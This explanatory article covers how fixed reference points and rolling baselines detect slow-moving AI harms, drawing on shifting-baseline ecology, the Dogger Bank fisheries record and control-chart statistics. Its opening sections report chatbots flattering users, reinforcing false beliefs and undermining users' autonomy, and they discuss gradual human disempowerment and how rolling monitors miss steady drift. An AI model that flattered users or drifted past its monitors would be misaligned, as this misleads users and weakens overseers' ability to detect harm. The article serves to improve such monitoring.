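# Fixed Reference Points and Rolling Baselines in Monitoring Slow-Moving AI Harms

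## What fixed references and rolling baselines are

Fixed references and rolling baselines are two kinds of comparison point for measurements taken over time. A fixed reference, such as a named version of an artificial intelligence (AI) model or a named year, is set once and kept. A rolling baseline, such as the average of the last twelve months or the score of the previous release, is updated as new measurements come in. When change is slow, the two can lead to opposite conclusions from the same data, and several of the harms that AI researchers worry about would develop slowly.

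A slow-moving AI harm builds up through steps too small to attract attention one at a time. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found excessive agreement with users to be widespread across 11 leading models. On average, a chatbot was 49% more likely than a human adviser to affirm what the user already thought, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. These findings describe flattery at one moment, and it would become a slow-moving harm if each release agreed with people a little more than the last. Professional skill could also decline gradually, if doctors read fewer scans unaided each year and nobody noticed until the software failed. Tolerance for accidents could grow in the same way, if a company that once investigated whenever a month brought a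 third incident came to regard three as normal, and later four.

Some slow changes do no harm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people who lose the ability to navigate by the stars while gaining satellite navigation. They can still see the world accurately and act on their own values. Comparison with a baseline can only show that something has changed, so whether the change is bad has to be judged separately.

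### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest case for worrying about slow harms. It argues that economies, states and cultures currently serve human wishes fairly well for two reasons. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems need people. A state that lives on taxes from its citizens' work, for example, has a reason to look after them. If AI can do the work better or more cheaply, people's influence and the systems' need for them both weaken, and the systems can drift away from what people want without any AI plotting against anyone. Competition adds to this drift because firms and governments that keep humans in charge are outcompeted by those that do not. Losses of human influence in one system then spread to the others, as when companies use new economic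 power to influence law and public opinion. Eventually, humans could lose the ability to command resources or affect outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues expect that loss to be permanent and count it as an existential catastrophe.

No single step in this story has to look alarming. In its milder version, the economy booms and public services improve while humans make a shrinking share of decisions. Labour's share of US national income, which Kulveit and colleagues mention, has stayed near 60% for over a century. If it fell by half a percentage point a year, each drop would hardly register beside the previous year's figure, but after thirty years the share would be 45%. They concede, though, that many of the systems they discuss have no external reference point for measuring the loss. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the same difficulty for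 armed forces, where small reductions in human control might go unnoticed until humans have already ceded authority.

The argument has critics. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines this scenario and a related one, and notes that both assume AI progress will continue without interruption. But the case for watching slow trends does not depend on the catastrophe, because flattery and lost skill would matter even if humans kept control of their civilization.

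### Twelve releases, each one point worse

Suppose a developer scores every release of a chatbot on the same 100-point safety test and ships a release if it scores no more than 2 points below the previous one. The original version, release 0, scores 90, and each later release scores exactly 1 point lower than the one before.

| Release | Score | Against the previous release | Against the average of the previous three | Against release 0 |
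|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89 | −1 | n/a | −1 |
| 2 | 88 | −1 | n/a | −2 |
| 3 | 87 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| 6 | 84 | −1 | −2 | −6 |
| 12 | 78 | −1 | −2 | −12 |

Every release passes without anyone breaking a rule or misreading a score, yet the twelfth is 12 points worse than release 0. With release 0 as a fixed reference and the same tolerance, release 3 would have failed.

The developer relies on a chained comparison, a series in which each item is compared only with the one before it. Using the average of the previous three releases instead does not fix the test, because the average falls along with the scores and is never more than 2 points above the newest one. An average of the previous four would be 2.5 points above the newest score and would detect this decline, but it would miss a decline of 0.8 points per release. Statisticians study this problem with control charts. Ecologists call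 its human form shifting baseline syndrome, in which each generation takes the depleted nature of its own youth as normal.

Fixed references have the same problem if people keep replacing them with newer ones, a practice called rebasing. Suppose the developer adopts a fixed reference but rebases after every second release. Releases 1 and 2 are 1 and 2 points below release 0, so they pass. Release 2 then becomes the new reference, releases 3 and 4 pass against it, and the pattern continues until the score reaches 78.

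Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, works out how much loss such a scheme can allow. Lonkar's subject is AI agents that rewrite their own prompts, tools and workflows. Let ε be the loss that a new version may show against the current reference, and let ρ be the loss that a new reference may show against the one it replaces. After K replacements,

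total loss from the original ≤ ε + ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_K.

The proof adds up the permitted steps. In the example, the developer has rebased five times by release 12 (at releases 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10), so with every tolerance at 2 points the limit is 2 + 5 × 2 = 12, which equals the loss in the table. Rebasing after every release, which amounts to a chained comparison, would raise the limit to 24, so a 2-point tolerance would permit a fall from 90 to 66 over twelve releases.

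The limit exists only because Lonkar requires a bridge test before each replacement. The operator measures the old and new references on the same material and blocks the switch if the new one is too much worse. The limit also assumes that the test and the mix of tasks stay the same throughout. If either changes, the steps can no longer simply be added together.

Real models change less smoothly than the imaginary chatbot. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three successive generations of four lines of openly available chat models on fixed sets of 200 questions. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, Google's Gemma line scored 44.8%, then 35.2%, then 29.7%. Comparing only the last two generations would show a loss of 5.5 points, but the total loss since the first was 15.1. But the same three models went from 31.7% to 65.0% on a test of social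 bias, and Alibaba's Qwen line rose from 42.5% to 51.3% on TruthfulQA before dropping to 24.7%. Across all lines and tests, scores fell in 47.5% of the steps between generations. The Gemma models also grew from 7 to 12 billion parameters, so the figures show how the product line's scores changed but cannot isolate a cause.

Flattery does not rise steadily either. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) scored it in Google's Gemini models on a scale from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 1.43, Gemini 2.5 Pro 1.94 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview 1.42. The newest model looks much better than the 2.5 model but scores almost the same as the 2.0 model. These comparisons call for some caution, because Flash is a smaller class of model than Pro and the main grader was Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview itself. Still, the example shows that even without a steady decline, one bad release can make the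 next look too good if the two are compared only with each other.

### Four reasons a number moves

In the twelve-release example, only the chatbot changes. A published figure can also change because the measuring instrument changed, the people judging or reporting changed, or people used the system more or less. Comparing the figure with a fixed reference or a rolling baseline is not enough to tell these causes apart.

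Monitoring usually aims to detect changes in the system. To isolate them, the questions, the scoring rule and all other conditions have to stay the same. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, therefore recommend scoring successive versions with one unchanged evaluator. They also recommend the reverse check, scoring one saved version with both the old and the new evaluator, so that any difference comes from the evaluator. This second check needs a frozen model, a version whose weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) do not change, so that someone can test it again later.

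Many companies now have one language model grade the answers of another, so the measuring instrument itself can change. When the supplier updates the grader, scores can fall while the product stays the same. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) addresses this with anchors, which are items kept unchanged so that measurements from different dates can be put on one scale. Li's anchors are old answers with human grades attached, and the current grader scores them again at regular intervals. Changes to the product can't affect these answers, so a shift in the gap between the grader's scores and the human grades points to a change in the grader. When Li swapped one real grading model for another, the method identified the grader as the source of the shift in all 60 runs. The method assumes that the human grades are still the right standard, which is itself a choice of fixed reference.

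Changes in the people are harder to identify. Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. They looked for conversations that could, for example, strengthen a user's false beliefs or take a personal decision away from the user. The share of such conversations rose, with a sharp increase around June 2025. New Claude models had come out shortly before, but the rise took months, and a new model alone would more likely have caused a sudden jump. Users may have grown more willing to reveal their troubles, or a different group of users may have started leaving ratings.

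Sharma and colleagues point out that the share of troubling conversations could also rise because the mix of ratings changed. Suppose the model gets 1,000 ratings a month, of which 20 concern troubling conversations and 500 are complaints about plain errors. If a better model eliminates 400 of those complaints, the troubling share rises from 2% to 3.3%, even though there are still only 20 such conversations. Sharma and colleagues could not attribute the increase to any single cause, and a fixed starting date would not have helped them, because the set of people leaving ratings could still change after that date.

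The amount of use mainly affects counts. A model that gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 10,000 will do so 100 times in a million conversations and 1,000 times in ten million. Gong and colleagues keep risk rates separate from cumulative exposure because more incidents may only mean more opportunities for failure. Still, ten times as many people received dangerous advice, and a regulator who watched only the rate would miss the increase. Monitoring slow harms therefore requires both the rate, to track how the system behaves, and the count, to track the damage.

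### What each kind of baseline is good for

Rolling baselines are well suited to detecting sudden changes. *MOSS* (2026) describes a monitor for search and recommendation systems that runs every four hours and compares each result with a weighted average of the last seven days. A drop of 1.5 points triggers a warning. Conditions are much the same as they were last week, so a broken update stands out. To catch declines that unfold over weeks, the monitor also compares the seven-day average with a thirty-day average and warns when the gap reaches 1 point. But the thirty-day average rolls as well, so a gradual decline over a year can lower both averages together without opening a gap large enough to trigger a warning.

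A rolling baseline also adapts to benign change. Suppose a developer decides that its chatbot refuses too many harmless medical questions and fixes the problem, so refusals fall by 10 percentage points. If the developer uses a fixed reference, that gap will appear in every later report, and staff may learn to ignore it. With a rolling baseline, the change triggers one alert, someone investigates, and the new level becomes the baseline. But a harmful change will also become the baseline if nobody investigates.

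Chained comparisons are useful for locating change. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of requests on which two consecutive versions of a system choose a different kind of outcome, such as answering or declining. An engineer can then inspect those requests. But adding these shares across updates doesn't reliably give the total change, which has to be measured by comparing the final version directly with the original. If 1% of requests change outcome at each of twelve updates, the final version may differ from the original on as many as 12% of requests, or on almost none if later updates reversed earlier ones.

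A fixed reference allows that direct comparison, but it has two weaknesses. First, it can become irrelevant. A safety test written for chatbots that only answer questions doesn't cover agents that send emails and move money, so a stable score on it is little evidence that the agents are safe. Gong and colleagues write that fixed references lose coverage as new kinds of failure emerge. Second, a reference can become impossible to measure again. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) notes that a provider may shut a model down, or keep its name and redirect requests to a successor. The old scores remain available, but nobody can test the old model on new questions. Social references are even harder to measure again, because nobody can go back and survey the labour market of 2019 about something that nobody thought to ask at the time.

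For these reasons, some proposals use both a fixed reference and a rolling baseline. *RADE* recommends running every update on a persistent set of tests and on a fresh one. Lonkar requires an update to beat the current version on at least one declared goal and to fall no more than a set margin below a fixed reference on any capability the operator has chosen to protect. Lonkar has so far supported the scheme with proofs and a simulation, but has not tried it on a working agent. If safety had been a protected capability for the imaginary chatbot, Lonkar's rule would have stopped release 3 however much the release had improved in other respects.

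## Fisheries and the shifting baseline syndrome

In a short 1995 essay, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described how a profession can end up with a rolling baseline without anyone choosing one. He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists takes the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal and measures later losses from there. By the time the next generation arrives, the stocks have shrunk further, and the smaller stocks become the new normal. Recovery targets shrink too, because scientists try to restore only what they believe has been lost.

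Suppose a stock loses a fifth of its fish during each 25-year career. Each retiring scientist can truthfully report a 20% decline. After four careers the stock has lost 59% of its original fish, but nobody has reported a loss close to that size. The arithmetic is similar to that of the twelve chatbot releases, with a career in place of a release cycle. But the chatbot's developer could still look up the score of release 0, whereas heavy fishing often began long before anyone surveyed the fish.

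Pauly wanted scientists to use old accounts of catches more, rather than dismiss them as anecdotes, as they tended to do. Such accounts can be badly wrong, and a manager who trusts them may set the wrong fishing limits. Many modern stock assessments address the shifting baseline differently, by including historical catches or estimating how depleted a stock already was when good data began.

### Generational and personal amnesia

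Papworth, Rist and colleagues (2009), in *Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation*, distinguished two forms of the syndrome. In generational amnesia, younger people don't know about past conditions because older people's experience never reached them, as with a 25-year-old fisher who has never heard of large cod. In personal amnesia, people forget their own experience and come to believe that things were always as they are now, as with a 60-year-old fisher who no longer remembers catching large cod.

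Interviews alone cannot establish either form of the syndrome. Papworth and colleagues set two conditions: the environment must really have changed, and the changes people perceive must match the biological data. If both hold, differences between age groups point to generational amnesia, and a belief that the past looked like the present points to personal amnesia. Without the data, an old fisher's stories of giant catches could be a memory illusion, a recollection of a past that never existed. Similarly, if a long-time user insists that a chatbot used to give better answers, nobody can tell whether the answers got worse or the user misremembers them unless someone saved the old ones.

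### What surveys of memory have found

Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, collected surveys that compared how younger and older people see environmental change. They found 73 studies from 30 countries, with 77 measures of perception on subjects such as fish catches, rainfall and pollution. The studies differed too much to combine their effect sizes in a meta-analysis, so Soga and Gaston counted votes. Each measure counted as one vote for whichever age group held the higher baseline, regardless of the size or statistical significance of the difference. If a measure contained several results, they classed it as unclear unless more than 70% of the results pointed the same way.

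Older people held the higher baseline in 55 of the 64 measures with a clear result, or 86%. If they had been equally likely to hold the higher or lower baseline on each measure, the probability of a split this lopsided would be below 1 in 1,000 by a sign test. Including the 13 unclear measures in the total lowers the share to 71%.

Vote counting shows the direction of a difference but not its size, and it gives a survey of a dozen people the same weight as a survey of a thousand. In Alaska, Alessa and colleagues found that the share of people who thought their water had deteriorated was over 70% lower among the young than among the old, while other studies found almost no difference. The studies were of moderate quality, averaging 2.0 out of 5. Only half considered any other factor, such as gender, that might explain the gap between age groups.

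Unpublished studies may also have skewed the count. Of the 23 measures concerning the depletion of natural resources, mostly fish, 22 pointed in the expected direction and none was unclear. Of the 42 concerning climate change, only 24 pointed in the expected direction, 11 were unclear and 7 pointed the other way. Fish stocks may have declined more visibly than the climate has changed. But Soga and Gaston also suspect publication bias, because fisheries researchers often set out to find age differences and may not have published when they found none.

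About 80% of the measures came from fishers, farmers and others who make a living from natural resources. Among the remaining groups, 12 of the 14 clear results were in the same direction, but few studies covered policymakers or scientists, even though Pauly's argument was about scientists.

More basically, every study questioned people at a single point in time. Young and old may differ because they grew up in different circumstances, and only surveys that follow a population for years could show its baseline falling. Most of the studies also lacked the precise historical records needed to check whether perceptions matched the data, as Papworth and colleagues require. Soga and Gaston reply that nearly all the studies took place where the environment really was deteriorating, which makes memory illusions an unlikely explanation. That is a fair reply about the direction of change, but people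 can be right that fish have declined and still be wrong about how much. Many of the surveys also asked about perceived change, and a 25-year-old who reports little change since childhood may be correct.

In *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery*, Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues (2025) compared people's perceptions of environmental change with records in Qunli New Town, a recently built district of Harbin in northeastern China. Nature there had declined and then partly recovered. Official figures put the number of fish species in the local river at 79 in the 1970s, 34 in 2000 and 64 in 2020. Most of the 1,018 people surveyed online correctly judged how green space, water quality and fish species had changed.

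How long people in Harbin had known the area predicted how much they knew about it, but their age did not. In the survey's statistical model, someone who got to know the area ten years later than an otherwise similar person would answer about 16% fewer questions correctly. This fits Pauly's argument that a person's baseline dates from the start of their career. A 55-year-old newcomer remembers no more of the old marsh than a 20-year-old. Similarly, an AI safety team could have many experienced people but nobody who worked with the early models.

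Baselines can also move upward when conditions improve. People who judge chatbots, for example, may come to expect better answers as the chatbots improve. Soga and Gaston found only nine measures on which younger people had a higher baseline than older people, but they could not tell whether such shifts are rare or seldom studied.

### The Dogger Bank

An organisation can also adopt a shifted baseline even when older evidence survives in archives. The Dogger Bank is a sandbank of 17,600 square kilometres in the North Sea, about 100 kilometres off northeastern England. In 2012 the Joint Nature Conservation Committee (JNCC), which advises the UK government, set objectives for restoring the British part of the bank to "favourable condition", after assessing the bank using data from the previous ten years. In *Conservation targets in marine protected area management suffer from shifting baseline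 syndrome*, Plumeridge and Roberts (2017) searched two centuries of books, catch statistics and testimony to parliamentary inquiries to find out what those data left out.

In 1840 a single vessel could catch about 1.2 tonnes of halibut on the bank in a day. Between 2006 and 2009 the recorded halibut catch of all vessels averaged 2.1 tonnes a year, which one boat in 1840 could have caught in two days. The cod catch fell 98%, from 5,287 tonnes in 1913 to an average of 114 tonnes a year in 2006–2009.

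Catches depend on how hard people fish as well as on how many fish there are, so Plumeridge and Roberts also looked for catch per unit of effort. A fish merchant told an inquiry in 1863 that boats used to catch 150 to 200 stone of halibut a day but now needed six days to catch 100 stone. That is about 17 stone a day, a decline of 89–92% in roughly twenty years.

The commissioners who heard this evidence nevertheless concluded in 1866 that the supply of fish was not diminishing, because total landings were still rising. Sailing trawlers, which dragged nets along the seabed, had recently moved onto the bank in large numbers. Their average daily catch had tripled since the 1850s, and some of their crews testified that fish were more plentiful than ever. Fishermen who used lines were catching far less per boat, but landings from the growing trawler fleet more than made up for their losses. By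 1884 a trawlerman was describing the same decline, saying that his boat had once caught several tons in less than a day but could now fish for 24 hours and catch less than half a ton.

The line fishermen wanted Parliament to restrict trawling, so they had a reason to exaggerate. Plumeridge and Roberts acknowledge this, but point out that witnesses from different places gave similar accounts even though they couldn't consult one another. The witnesses also described steep early losses of large species, a pattern researchers have found in other heavily fished seas. A percentage based on one merchant's recollection deserves little trust, but the general decline is much harder to dismiss, especially since trawlermen, who had no interest in blaming trawlers, reported it too.

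The old testimony also mostly concerns fish, while the JNCC's objectives concern the seabed. The earliest seabed samples that Plumeridge and Roberts could use date from the 1920s, after decades of intensive trawling, so nobody can say exactly what an untouched seabed on the bank looked like. But they still reach much further back than ten years. Large populations of two kinds of clam disappeared from parts of the bank between the 1920s and the 1950s, and the total weight of animals living in the seabed fell by 30% between the 1950s and 1987.

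### Different remedies for memory and for records

*A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions* (Whitehead and Hare, 2025) cites the Dogger Bank as a case of shifting baseline syndrome and notes that the word "amnesia" draws attention to an unconscious loss of knowledge. That description fits the surveys of fishers and farmers, which concern memory, better than the Dogger Bank case, which concerns institutional records. The JNCC did not have to rely on anyone's memory of 1840, because the testimony was in the parliamentary archives, where Plumeridge and Roberts found it with a keyword search. In 2011 an intergovernmental steering group for the bank acknowledged that it did not know what condition to aim for. It expected new surveys to fill the gap, but these could only describe the bank's condition at the time.

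Where memory is the problem, Soga and Gaston recommend restoring natural areas, even small ones, so that people can experience a healthier environment. They also recommend that schools and museums teach people about past conditions, but warn that information often has weak and short-lived effects. In Harbin, people who were more interested in nature and stayed longer on each visit knew more about the area, while those who got their information from television knew less about its past. One resident had heard on television that the river had never been seriously polluted this century, which was untrue.

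None of this would have helped the JNCC, which needed a procedure requiring a search of historical sources before anyone set a target. Conversely, a good archive won't change public expectations if nobody reads it. But the two problems can reinforce each other. Gao and colleagues warn that officials who expect little public support for ambitious restoration may settle for modest aims.

Even without written records, researchers can sometimes reconstruct a baseline from physical remains. In *Overcoming Shifting Baselines*, Lilkendey, Hegg and colleagues (2025) analysed 213 ear bones of snapper from New Zealand. The oldest came from 13th- and 14th-century Māori rubbish heaps and the newest from fish caught by 2020. These bones grow in layers whose chemistry reflects the surrounding water, so a laser scan from the core outwards shows where each fish lived over its lifetime. Snapper had moved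 from estuaries to saltier water, and the researchers link the shift to New Zealand's industrialisation. The timing is approximate because they had no samples from between the 18th century and 1975.

Ecologists can learn from those bones even though nobody threw them away for that purpose. Saved chatbot conversations could be useful in the same way, because researchers can check old answers for a harm that nobody had thought of when the model was running.

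### Which past date to use

A common objection to historical baselines is that no past date is the natural one. Whitehead and Hare trace human influence in the British Isles back at least 40,000 years, to when elephants and rhinoceroses lived there. Even New Zealand's pre-industrial snapper lived off a coast that people had already changed. Māori settlers cleared the forest from one lowland region within 60 to 155 years of arriving. *Marine constraints as philosophical opportunities* (2025) argues that more facts about the past would not settle the matter. Scientists constructing a baseline for a coral reef still have to choose how to describe its changes, and they pay more attention to some kinds of organism than to others.

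One such dispute concerned the Living Planet Index, which tracks the average change in wild vertebrate populations since 1970. Brian Leung and colleagues had shown that the steep average decline in the index depended on a small percentage of populations, while many others were stable or growing. Mehrabi and Naidoo (2022), in *Shifting baselines and biodiversity success stories*, welcomed the analysis but cautioned against treating the stable populations as successes, because many species had suffered critical losses before 1970. The two positions are compatible, since a population that numbered 1,000 in 1900, 100 in 1970 and 110 today would have grown by 10% since 1970 but shrunk by 89% since 1900.

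*Past, present, and future of the Living Planet Index* (Ledger, Loh and colleagues, 2023) explains that the index starts in 1970 to deal with uneven data, since long-running monitoring programmes were mostly in Europe and North America. An earlier start would have left out much of the world. The 2022 edition, which covered 31,821 populations, found an average decline of 69% between 1970 and 2018. That decline is worth knowing about even though nature was already depleted in 1970 and the figure excludes earlier losses.

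A reference point therefore has to make change measurable, but it doesn't have to be an ideal, because how much to restore is a separate decision. Plumeridge and Roberts treat the reference point as the goal when they argue that conservation should strive for the seabed's pre-industrial state. Someone could accept their evidence of loss and still prefer a Dogger Bank that supports some fishing.

A single assessment can also use several reference points. *Reference state and benchmark concepts for better biodiversity conservation in contemporary ecosystems* (2020) describes how a 2019 global assessment of nature used a prehistoric baseline for the extent and condition of ecosystems and a baseline of 1500 for vertebrate extinctions. Readers of such an assessment need to know which baseline applies to each figure, as they do when climate scientists report warming against different reference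 periods.

Comparison with a past date, however, cannot by itself show whether a policy worked. *Importance of Baseline Specification in Evaluating Conservation Interventions* (2014) recommends considering a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the policy. If a population of 100 falls to 80 under protection but would have fallen to 60 without it, protection has helped, although a comparison with the starting point shows only a loss. The JNCC planned to judge management of the Dogger Bank against a counterfactual, its prediction of the bank's future condition if nobody met the objectives. This comparison can show managers whether protection helps, but not how much the bank had lost before 2012.

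## Control charts and why a rolling baseline misses steady drift

Fisheries scientists rarely have measurements from before the decline began, but factories and hospitals often do. Many of them compare new measurements with old ones on a control chart, which plots a measure over time with limits that separate ordinary variation from a signal. Some control charts detect slow drift well if the limits do not move with the data.

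### The Shewhart chart

Suppose a company gives its chatbot the same prompts every month and records the percentage of answers that flatter the user. When the chatbot has not changed, the figure averages 20%, with a standard deviation (σ, or sigma) of 1 percentage point. Walter Shewhart, who introduced control charts in 1924, put the limits 3 sigma either side of the average, which here means 17% and 23%. A result of 21% is therefore unremarkable, but 24% is worth investigating.

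If results are independent and follow a normal distribution, about 3 in 1,000 from a stable process will fall outside the control limits and cause a false alarm. Even without a normal distribution, the share is no more than about 11%, according to *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*.

Analysts use control charts in two main phases. In Phase I they study past data, investigate odd results, remove those with a known and fixable cause, and set the limits from a stable period. In Phase II they plot each new result against those limits, which act as a fixed reference with an allowance for noise. *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts* proposes a Phase III, in which analysts regularly check whether the limits still fit and update them if necessary. If they update the limits too readily, the fixed reference becomes a rolling baseline.

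The limits also depend on how analysts estimate sigma. *Making data count* (2019), a guide for health-service staff from NHS England and NHS Improvement, advises calculating it from the changes between successive points rather than from each point's distance to the overall average. If the measure jumped or drifted during Phase I, using distances from the average counts that movement as ordinary variation and makes the limits too wide. In the guide's example, limits based on the overall standard deviation missed two dramatic changes that the narrower limits caught.

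### Charts that add up small gaps

A Shewhart chart judges each result separately, so it is slow to detect a small change that persists. If flattery rose to 21% and stayed there, most months would still fall well inside the limits. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which Page proposed in 1954, adds the small gaps together. It first expresses each result xₜ as a distance from the starting average μ₀, measured in sigmas:

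yₜ = (xₜ − μ₀) / σ

It then keeps a running total for increases and another for decreases:

Cₜ⁺ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁⁺ + yₜ − k)

Cₜ⁻ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁⁻ − yₜ − k)

The allowance k is usually half the shift the analyst wants to detect quickly, so k = 0.5 suits a shift of one sigma. The chart signals when either total exceeds a threshold h, often 5. Neither total can fall below zero, so a long run of good results cannot offset later bad ones. If flattery stays at 21%, each month adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 to the upper total, and the chart signals in the eleventh month.

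The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), which Roberts proposed in 1959, gives recent results more weight than old ones:

zₜ = λxₜ + (1 − λ)zₜ₋₁, starting from z₀ = μ₀

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. The chart signals when zₜ leaves the limits

μ₀ ± Lσ√( (λ / (2 − λ)) × [1 − (1 − λ)²ᵗ] ),

where L sets their width. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* calculates how many periods each chart takes, on average, to signal after a sudden shift. The first row shows the average wait for a false alarm.

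| Size of shift | Shewhart, 3-sigma limits | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | EWMA, λ = 0.2, L = 2.938 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5σ | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1σ | 44 | 10 | 10 |
| 3σ | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

A CUSUM chart detects a half-sigma shift about four times as fast as a Shewhart chart and gives fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart is slightly faster for large shifts, so analysts often run the two together.

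### Drift against a moving average

All three charts measure from μ₀, which stays fixed. To see what happens when it moves, suppose that the measure drifts by d per period and ignore the noise, so that xₜ = μ₀ + dt. The average of the previous w periods is

μ₀ + d × [(t − 1) + (t − 2) + … + (t − w)] / w = μ₀ + d × [t − (w + 1)/2].

Subtracting this from xₜ gives the gap from the rolling baseline, and subtracting μ₀ gives the gap from the fixed start:

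gap from the rolling baseline = d(w + 1)/2

gap from the fixed start = dt

The second gap grows for as long as the drift lasts, but the first does not depend on t, so it stops growing once the window has filled with drifting data. From then on, the average of the last w periods equals the level of the process (w + 1)/2 periods ago, and it stays that far behind however long the drift continues. In the example of the twelve chatbot releases, d was 1 point and w was 3, so the first gap levelled off at 2 points.

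In this example, flattery rises by 0.1 points (0.1σ) a month after at least twelve stable months. The table shows the gap, in sigmas, from a fixed starting baseline and from a rolling twelve-month baseline, with the upper CUSUM total for each (k = 0.5).

| Month of drift | Gap from fixed start | Gap from 12-month average | CUSUM, fixed start | CUSUM, 12-month average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0 | 0 |
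| 12 | 1.2 | 0.65 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| 15 | 1.5 | 0.65 | 5.5 | 1.1 |
| 30 | 3.0 | 0.65 | 32.5 | 3.3 |
| 42 | 4.2 | 0.65 | 70.3 | 5.1 |

With a baseline fixed at the start, the CUSUM passes its threshold of 5 in month 15, and the gap reaches the 3-sigma limit in month 30. With the rolling baseline, the gap never exceeds 0.65σ. The CUSUM then grows by only 0.65 − 0.5 = 0.15 a month and does not pass its threshold until month 42, when flattery has risen from 20% to 24.2%.

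A shorter window is worse. With w = 8 the gap settles at 0.45σ, below the allowance of 0.5σ, so the total stays at zero however long the drift lasts. In general, a CUSUM on a rolling gap accumulates nothing if d is at most 2k/(w + 1). Longer windows help, but at this rate of drift the gap would need a 59-month window to reach 3σ.

Random variation will eventually push even the eight-month chart over its threshold. At a constant gap of 0.5σ, where the total would stay at zero without noise, this takes 38 periods on average. That figure is only a rough guide, because it assumes independent errors and the errors in a rolling gap are correlated. Even when the alarm comes, the chart shows a gap of about 0.5σ, and someone who investigates may dismiss it without learning that the measure has moved by nearly 4σ since the drift began.

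An EWMA is easy to misuse because it can be compared with a fixed reference or used as a rolling baseline. If the analyst plots the EWMA against limits around a fixed μ₀, the chart detects the example's drift in month 14. If the analyst instead measures each new result from the latest EWMA, the gap levels off at d/λ, which is 0.5σ when λ = 0.2. The MOSS monitor for search systems uses its seven-day average as a rolling baseline in the same way.

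### What a fixed reference costs

A fixed reference preserves any error in the starting estimate. The average of 20 stable periods typically misses the true average by about σ/√20, or 0.22σ. That error shifts every later result in the same direction, and collecting more data later does not correct it. With only 5 starting periods, the typical error is 0.45σ, nearly the whole allowance of a standard CUSUM. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) points out that CUSUM and EWMA charts assume analysts know the average before the change. It also lists methods that estimate whether and when a change occurred without that knowledge.

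After a benign change, a chart with fixed limits may signal every month. It can also hide a later deterioration, as NHS England and NHS Improvement illustrate with dice. They rolled an ordinary die 15 times to represent weekly counts of successful treatments, then added 20 to the next 12 rolls to represent a better treatment. For the last three weeks, they rolled a die numbered 4, 5 and 6 and added only 10. The expected score rises from 3.5 to 23.5, then falls to 15. The last three weeks still look like an improvement against limits calculated from the first 15 weeks. Recalculating the limits from the start of the new treatment makes the drop visible.

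Changes in case mix, meaning the kinds of patients a hospital treats, can also move a measure away from its fixed reference. Suppose 2% of routine patients and 10% of emergency patients die. A hospital with 900 routine and 100 emergency patients should expect 28 deaths. If the mix changes to 700 and 300, the hospital should expect 44 deaths, and its death rate will rise from 2.8% to 4.4% even if care is as good as before.

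Analysts usually handle this with risk adjustment. They estimate each patient's expected result from characteristics such as age and illness, then chart the difference between actual and expected results. Here the hospital would subtract 28 from the first figure and 44 from the second, and the chart would stay flat. If users began to ask a chatbot more medical questions, the company could make the same adjustment by estimating a separate rate of bad answers for each type of question.

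But risk adjustment needs its own reference. The 2% and 10% come from some past period, and if the hospital re-estimates them every year from its latest deaths, worsening care will raise the expected number of deaths and the chart won't show the decline. The method also depends on staff keeping honest and consistent records. If they start classing more routine patients as emergencies, expected deaths will rise even though patients are no sicker.

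### When health services allow new limits

Keeping the limits and changing them both have drawbacks, so health services publish rules for recalculating them. NHS England and NHS Improvement tell their staff to recalculate only if the chart shows a statistically significant improvement or deterioration, staff can identify a real change in the process that caused it, and the change has lasted for an appropriate number of data points. Staff should also talk to the people running the process before recalculating.

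The guide does not specify how many points to use, but using too few can produce false signals. In the dice example, an analyst who recalculated the limits after four weeks of the new treatment got signals in weeks 22, 25 and 27, although nobody had changed the dice in that time. NHS Education for Scotland's *SPC charts* sets a minimum of 20 points for calculating limits on the most common type of chart. It also recommends freezing the baseline during improvement work, provided that the baseline period shows no signs of an unusual cause.

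A training scenario in the English guide shows why the order matters. A hospital starts texting patients reminders of their appointments. In the 16 weeks before the launch, the chart's average was 20 missed appointments. Seven data points later, staff believe the messages are working, but the chart shows no significant change. The analyst has recalculated the average from all the data, including the new points, which lowered it to 18.9 and partly absorbed the improvement. When the average and limits are locked after the first 16 weeks, the improvement is clear.

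In the scenario, the hospital had also begun to favour high-risk patients, who miss fewer appointments, during the same seven weeks, so the messages might not have caused the improvement. Three months later, the old limits still show a long improvement. New limits, calculated from the start of the trial, put the average at 11 and show that missed appointments have recently been rising again. The hospital needed both sets of limits to detect the improvement and the later rise.

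Requiring an identifiable cause is the best protection against drift. If a measure worsens and nobody can explain why, the limits stay the same and the chart keeps signalling. But the rules treat improvement and deterioration alike. If a hospital cuts its staff and waiting times lengthen permanently, the change is significant, explained and lasting, so the rules would let the hospital adopt the longer waits as its new baseline.

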